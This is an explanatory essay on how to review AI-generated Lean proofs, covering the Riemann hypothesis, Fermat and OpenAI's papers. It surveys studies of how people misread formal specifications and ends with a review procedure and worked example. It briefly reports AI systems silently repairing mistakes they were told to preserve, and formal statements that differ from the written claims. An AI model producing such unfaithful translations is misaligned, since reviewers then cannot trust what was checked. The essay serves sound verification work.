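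The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis, which is narrower than the result in some headlines. Alpöge announced a proof of the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", a name mathematicians often use for a claim about much broader families than his project covers. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the project contains four theorems, which cover only Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function.

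### Why nobody had to read 17 million lines

The kernel checked the steps of the proof, so people didn't have to. They also didn't have to check the meaning of the intermediate definitions, because the final theorem mentions only the zeta function as Mathlib defines it. For example, the proof makes heavy use of theta lifts, a construction from number theory. If the code defined theta lifts in a way that no number theorist would accept, its lemmas would still be true of whatever it had defined, and the final theorem would mean the same thing. The strange definition would matter only to someone who wanted to understand or reuse the middle of the proof.

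This was a favourable case because the statement was already in Mathlib. Buzzard describes a less favourable one, a proof of the classification of finite simple groups by an AI system from the company Axiom. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Mathlib doesn't define most of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptions outside the general families, so the file with the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

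He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is good evidence against some errors. If a wrong definition left a real simple group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and a sound kernel would not accept any proof of it. But if a definition were too broad and let groups onto the list that don't belong there, the claim would be easier to prove. A reviewer therefore has more to read to check Axiom's statement than to check a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, regardless of the length of either proof.

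### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October (date from Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). About 45% came with some Lean code. Buzzard wrote in November that for many of the papers, nobody had yet answered all four of his questions. He had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail.

"Some Lean code" may not cover a paper's main theorem, as with the roughly 38 results mentioned in the first section. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) says they believe OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture in topology, is another example. Buzzard's figures are slightly inconsistent, since 45% of 722 is about 325 papers but he counts 290 theorems with code. Depending on which count is used, only 35% to 40% of the papers have Lean code that states their main theorem.

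Running comparator might not expose such a gap. OpenAI keeps the formal statement for its paper on Lech's conjecture in a folder named `ComparatorChallenges`, which suggests that the company wrote its own challenge files. That statement is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Comparator could correctly report that the code proves that corollary, and a reader who saw only the result might think Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

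OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the code made papers more reliable. Since 55% of the papers had no code, three papers chosen at random would all come from that group about 17% of the time. If the three shared a single error, as Buzzard's description suggests, the result is even less surprising. A better reason to trust the Lean results on this point is that a kernel rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign, although it can't detect a wrong sign in the theorem's statement.

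Lean code can also be correct without verifying the written proof it is based on. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. In the first, an AI receives a correct formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any proof of the statement that Lean accepts. In the second, it has to translate the whole text faithfully, including every definition and every step of the argument. An AI can succeed at the first task by replacing a faulty step in the written proof with one that works, but the written proof is still faulty.

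OpenAI announced in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up" in finite time. One paper argues that the Lean proof of this result does not correspond to the written one. That doesn't cast doubt on the theorem if its formal statement is right, but someone who takes a lemma from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully. Experts can still agree on the meaning of one short statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

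### How outsiders checked the Fermat proof

The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in September, raised fewer questions about the statement because Mathlib already contained it. Anthropic reports that comparator confirmed that the proved statement matches Mathlib's, and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the code, following a published exposition of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

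Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the code. His own computer quickly ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and he compiled the proof there.

According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard also ran the standard checking tool and looked for signs of cheating. He had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since such lines can change how Lean processes the rest of the code. The agent found about 100, which defined a convenience tactic. Buzzard concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely and that the code plainly developed the mathematics the proof needs.

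This review was useful, but less thorough than the review of the Riemann proof two months later. Buzzard depended on a machine supplied by the company whose work he was checking. The search for unusual lines could have missed something, because a proof in Lean can run arbitrary code. He also mentioned that OpenAI's models had found no soundness bugs in the version of Lean that Anthropic used, but earlier searches had missed bugs that better models later found.

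Less depended on the outcome, however, than for the Riemann hypothesis, where the Lean code was the only proof available. Buzzard already put the probability that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9%, and thinks most number theorists would say 100%. An undetected flaw in the Lean code would have embarrassed Anthropic without giving anyone much reason to doubt the theorem.

### Certainty without explanation

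Many mathematicians find a correct proof unsatisfying if nobody can explain it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argued that a formal proof "is not worth much if nobody uses it". They want formal libraries that help people generalise results, connect different fields and improve definitions. They fear that a rush to formalise everything will waste money and discourage good research.

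Avigad and colleagues give the example of a sphere-packing theorem that the company Math, Inc. formalised with AI in February. A team of mathematicians who were already formalising the theorem tried to clean up the AI's code, but found it easier to discard it and start again, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect that the Fermat code will have little lasting value either. This seems to conflict with Buzzard's earlier remark to Anthropic that such code was now "robust enough to be built upon". The two views are compatible if he meant that AI agents can build on it, as they did within the project, even though people have found that much harder.

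The Riemann proof is a more extreme case. Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain it from beginning to end. Formal proofs may also make writing an explanation less urgent. Lance Fortnow observes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow.

The reply is that correctness and understanding are separate questions, and that establishing correctness is valuable even without understanding. Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an explanation, but thinks formal proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI-generated results.

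A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Masullo wrote it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument.

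Knowing that a proof is correct also makes it safer to spend time explaining it. Within a day of Alpöge's announcement, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gave an illustrated map of the argument in 14 components, linked to the Lean code. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with three AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. The guide is far from complete, since it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. With an ordinary draft, readers would have to wonder whether anyone could fill those gaps. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but Rubinstein still has to check that the code supports all thirteen statements.

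The two questions are harder to separate when the formal statement depends on new definitions. A reviewer could accept a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding the proof, because experts already understand the statement. But someone has to understand the mathematics to check Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, or to check that one of OpenAI's formal theorems matches its paper. Avigad and colleagues describe most of OpenAI's write-ups as impenetrable and say many of the formal and informal versions differ in subtle or significant ways. Poor explanations therefore make premise 1 harder to check, even if every kernel accepts the proof.

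## How people misread formal statements, and a procedure for review

Tests can expose a bad formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether a statement means what it should. In experiments, people reading formal specifications often get this wrong. They tend to accept statements they should reject, and they are about as confident when wrong as when right.

### Misreadings of temporal logic

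Linear temporal logic is a small language for describing how a system may behave over time. It adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying how people understand it after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining it in a talk and an audience with some knowledge of the logic didn't notice. They asked students on a logic course, and researchers who already knew the logic, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

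| Group | People | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

Many students misread "until". "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but about half of the first group of students and 9 of the 11 in the second overlooked this. Another formula means that whenever a red light is on, it is off one step later and on again the step after. Some people translated this as "red blinks forever", but it is also true of a light that never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suspect that people might have avoided this error if the task had also asked for one sequence of states that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

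Because error rates are higher for writing, reviewers who restate a theorem in Lean and find that their version differs from the original may well have made the mistake themselves.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a task closer to review. They showed 62 people specifications for the blue team in a simple game of capture the flag, and asked whether every plan that met the specification would win. Participants were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did worst on specifications that allowed the blue team to lose, perhaps because they found one winning plan and stopped looking. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

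### Judging specifications and statements written by AI

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, report an experiment with 86 Python programmers. Participants saw ten short functions, each paired with a postcondition written by a language model, and judged whether each postcondition was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Half of the postconditions were correct, so a postcondition that a participant accepted had about a 59% chance of being correct.

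One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The faulty postcondition kept repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required the answer [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the people who saw the faulty version noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Explanations in English didn't help overall, even when they were exact. When an explanation left out part of the postcondition, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while they worked. They often used counterexamples, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had.

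These results don't transfer directly to verified programs. The incorrect postconditions in the experiment rejected some right answers, whereas the errors that remain after a proof is accepted are mostly postconditions that are too weak. Participants rated how completely each postcondition described the function, but for the correct postconditions these ratings had only a 0.18 correlation with a measure of how many bugs each would catch. Kaufman and Murali conclude that programmers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but the correlation, though real, is too weak for a reviewer to rely on.

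The closest evidence on Lean comes from the human checks that Zhang and colleagues used to validate their model judges. Three reviewers scored 59 of Aristotle's translations of textbook statements. Any two reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. Across all the checks, Lean later showed that the majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One had dropped the condition a ≤ b, which made the statement false.

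Even a low error rate per statement can affect many papers. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts in mathematical optimisation compared 494 Lean statements with the 20 research papers they came from, two experts to a paper. Lean had already accepted complete proofs of all 494 statements. The experts found 21 unfaithful statements, about 4%, but these were spread over 7 of the 20 papers. The experts' judgment was the standard, so the figures don't show how many errors they missed.

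### What a "verified" mark does to attention

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) analysed sessions with 23 students on a linear algebra course. Their system translates each step of a student's written proof into Lean, tries to verify it, and shows the student an English version of what it checked. It gives verified steps a green mark.

Experts judged that the system had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (just under 19%), so the translations were less reliable for the steps that most needed checking. A common cause was a small slip that kept the Lean version from compiling. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. The translating model then repaired the step, despite instructions to preserve mistakes.

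The students' judgments of whether a step had been translated faithfully matched the experts' on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In 11 rounds of revision, a student discovered a mistake because the system's version differed from what they had written. When students missed an unfaithful translation, it was usually on a step with a green mark, because they looked first at the steps with error messages.

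The students had advantages that a reviewer of an AI-written proof lacks. They were checking their own sentences, in English, and a researcher kept asking them whether each translation was what they meant. The 83% figure is also based on at most 40 steps.

Students became more confident mainly as they checked that each step matched what they had meant, not as soon as they saw a green mark. But one student trusted the system more because there was Lean code behind it, while admitting that reading the code had added little.

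Labels can also make people overestimate how much of a product is verified. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, put a "formally verified" icon beside certain features of a password manager. Three of its ten users thought the whole program was verified, and one said this was because the icon appeared in several places. In a follow-up survey of 200 people, formal verification made participants more willing to use a password manager. Neither the first study nor the survey tested whether people relied too much on the label.

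None of these experiments measured how often experienced reviewers of AI-written Lean proofs approve a wrong statement, or whether seeing the checker's verdict first makes them more likely to do so. A direct test would give such reviewers accepted proofs, plant errors in some of the statements, show the verdict to only half of the reviewers, and count the errors each group missed. Until someone runs this test, advice on how to review has to rely on evidence from related studies.

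### A review procedure

The order of the review steps below is meant to counter the errors described above. The experiments support the reasons for this order, but none tested the whole procedure.

1. Write the claim in words before reading the formal version. Work from the paper or the original problem, and settle the details that Lean will force someone to settle, such as what kind of number each variable is and whether zero counts. A reviewer who starts with the Lean text is likely to ask only whether it looks reasonable, and people say yes to that too easily.
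2. List every definition the statement uses and open the unfamiliar ones. This includes definitions behind symbols and everything the submitter wrote. A familiar name invites the reader to assume the usual meaning, so this has to happen before the reviewer forms a view of the theorem.
3. Write down what should follow from the statement and what should not, then test it in Lean. For each new definition, name at least one object that should satisfy it and one that shouldn't, and include an extreme case. Writing the predictions first makes it harder to explain away a surprising result. It also forces the reviewer to look for counterexamples without waiting for a suspicion.
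4. Only then look at the checker's output for the submitted proof, because a row of green marks may discourage the reviewer from asking whether the statement is the intended one.

A reviewer could spend hours on a statement whose proof doesn't compile. A script can discard such files first, as long as the reviewer doesn't treat successful compilation as evidence that a statement expresses the intended claim.

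### A worked exercise

Suppose someone submits a proof that a sequence of natural numbers is eventually constant if it never decreases and never exceeds some bound. The Lean file contains a definition and a theorem, shown here without its proof:

```
def EventuallyConstant (a : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ N, ∀ n ≤ N, a n = a N

theorem settles (a : ℕ → ℕ) (hmono : Monotone a)
    (hbound : ∃ M, ∀ n, a n ≤ M) : EventuallyConstant a
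```

**Step 1.** Before opening the file, the reviewer writes: "The sequence is infinite and starts at a(0). Each term is at least as large as the one before, and equal terms are allowed. If some number M is at least as large as every term, then from some position on, all the terms are the same."

**Step 2.** The reviewer lists two definitions. "`Monotone`, from Mathlib, means that if m ≤ n, then a(m) ≤ a(n), which matches 'never decreases'. `EventuallyConstant`, defined by the submitter, means that there is a position N such that a(n) = a(N) for every n ≤ N."

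A careful reviewer may see the fault at this point, but someone who expects the words "from N on" can easily overlook one symbol. Suppose this reviewer overlooks it.

**Step 3.** The reviewer writes: "0, 1, 2, 2, 2, … should count as eventually constant. 0, 1, 2, 3, … should not, because it never stops growing." Lean proves the first prediction. The reviewer can't prove the second, so tries the opposite:

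```
example : EventuallyConstant (fun n => n) := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Lean accepts this, so the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … counts as eventually constant. The proof chooses N = 0. The only natural number n ≤ 0 is zero, and a(0) = a(0). The same choice works for every sequence, so the conclusion of `settles` is trivial. The definition should have had `n ≥ N`. The first prediction alone would not have revealed this, because a definition that every sequence satisfies will accept every sequence that should count.

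**Step 4.** The reviewer reads the output and writes: "Lean accepts the proof, which uses only standard axioms. I reject the submission because `EventuallyConstant` is true of every sequence. The intended theorem is true but needs a new proof."

Reading the output first might have been quicker here. The whole proof can be `⟨0, by simp⟩`, and Lean would then warn that neither `hmono` nor `hbound` is used. But a longer proof could mention both assumptions without needing them, and Lean would not give the warning.

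Software can automate part of step 3. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drops each assumption in turn, checks whether the proof still works, and searches for counterexamples. It would flag `settles`. On 1,527 statements already labelled for faithfulness, 88% to 96% of its flags were right, depending on what counted as a flag, but it caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which only a comparison with the original claim can reveal.

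### What the author should supply

An author can make this review much shorter. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, December 2025) started a discussion of what the Lean community should expect from someone who claims a new theorem. The participants' suggestions and the evidence above point to five things an author can do.

The first is a small file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. If the reviewer approves it, it can also serve as a challenge file. Elliot Glazer wanted open problems in standalone files that anyone can paste into Lean's online editor, so that both sides of a dispute see the same output.

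The author should also introduce as few definitions as possible, because the reviewer has to read each one. This can be hard when Mathlib lacks the needed concepts. At the time, Formal Conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of definitions and supporting results still to be moved to Mathlib. Rute would accept an added axiom for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

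Each new definition needs test cases, including one that should fail it. Joseph Myers pointed out that a definition may need more lemmas to be convenient in proofs than to show that it means what its author intended. A reviewer needs only the lemmas that show its meaning. For `EventuallyConstant`, asking for a proof that 0, 1, 2, 3, … doesn't qualify would have been enough to expose the mistake, because the author could not have supplied one.

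A description in words should match the formal statement completely, since an incomplete one can be worse than none. If the theorem comes from a paper, the author should say which numbered result each Lean theorem represents and where the two differ. Timothy Chow thought that an average referee would find it very hard to match a Lean theorem to one in a preprint, even with a cooperative author.

Finally, the author should pin the exact versions of Lean, Mathlib and any other library, because a later change to a definition can alter what a theorem means even if its text stays the same. Che and colleagues measured this on 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files, treating every theorem in the earlier version as already reviewed, which gave 12,898 simulated reviews. The changes affected the meaning or underlying definitions of 118 reviewed statements, and comparing the text of the statements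 would have missed 78 of them. Many of the changes were harmless, but a person has to look at them to know. A review should therefore name the version it covers, and someone should repeat it if a definition behind the statement changes.

### When to decline a verdict

A reviewer can record "unsure" instead of accepting or rejecting, as the tool by Che and colleagues allows. This is the honest answer if the reviewer can't complete a step of the procedure.

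That can happen at any step. The source may be too ambiguous to restate, as Erdős Problem 728 was before the forum chose a reading. The statement may depend on definitions that the reviewer doesn't understand or has no time to read, such as those of the sporadic groups in the proof by Axiom's system. A prediction may fail for reasons the reviewer can't explain. Or the author may not have given the versions needed to rebuild the project.

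A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide, because people in these experiments were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A safer test is whether the reviewer can restate the theorem without looking at it and, for each new definition, give one example that satisfies it and one that doesn't. A reviewer who can't do this should pass the statement to someone who knows the subject. Glazer considered a referee reviewing a paper that leaves a technical lemma to Lean, and thought there was probably no better advice than to consult a Lean expert.

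A reviewer who declines can still report what they checked, so that the next reviewer knows where to start. They might write, "Lean 4.36 accepts this theorem from the three standard axioms, and the statement matches the paper if the file's definition of a planar graph is correct. I have not checked that definition."
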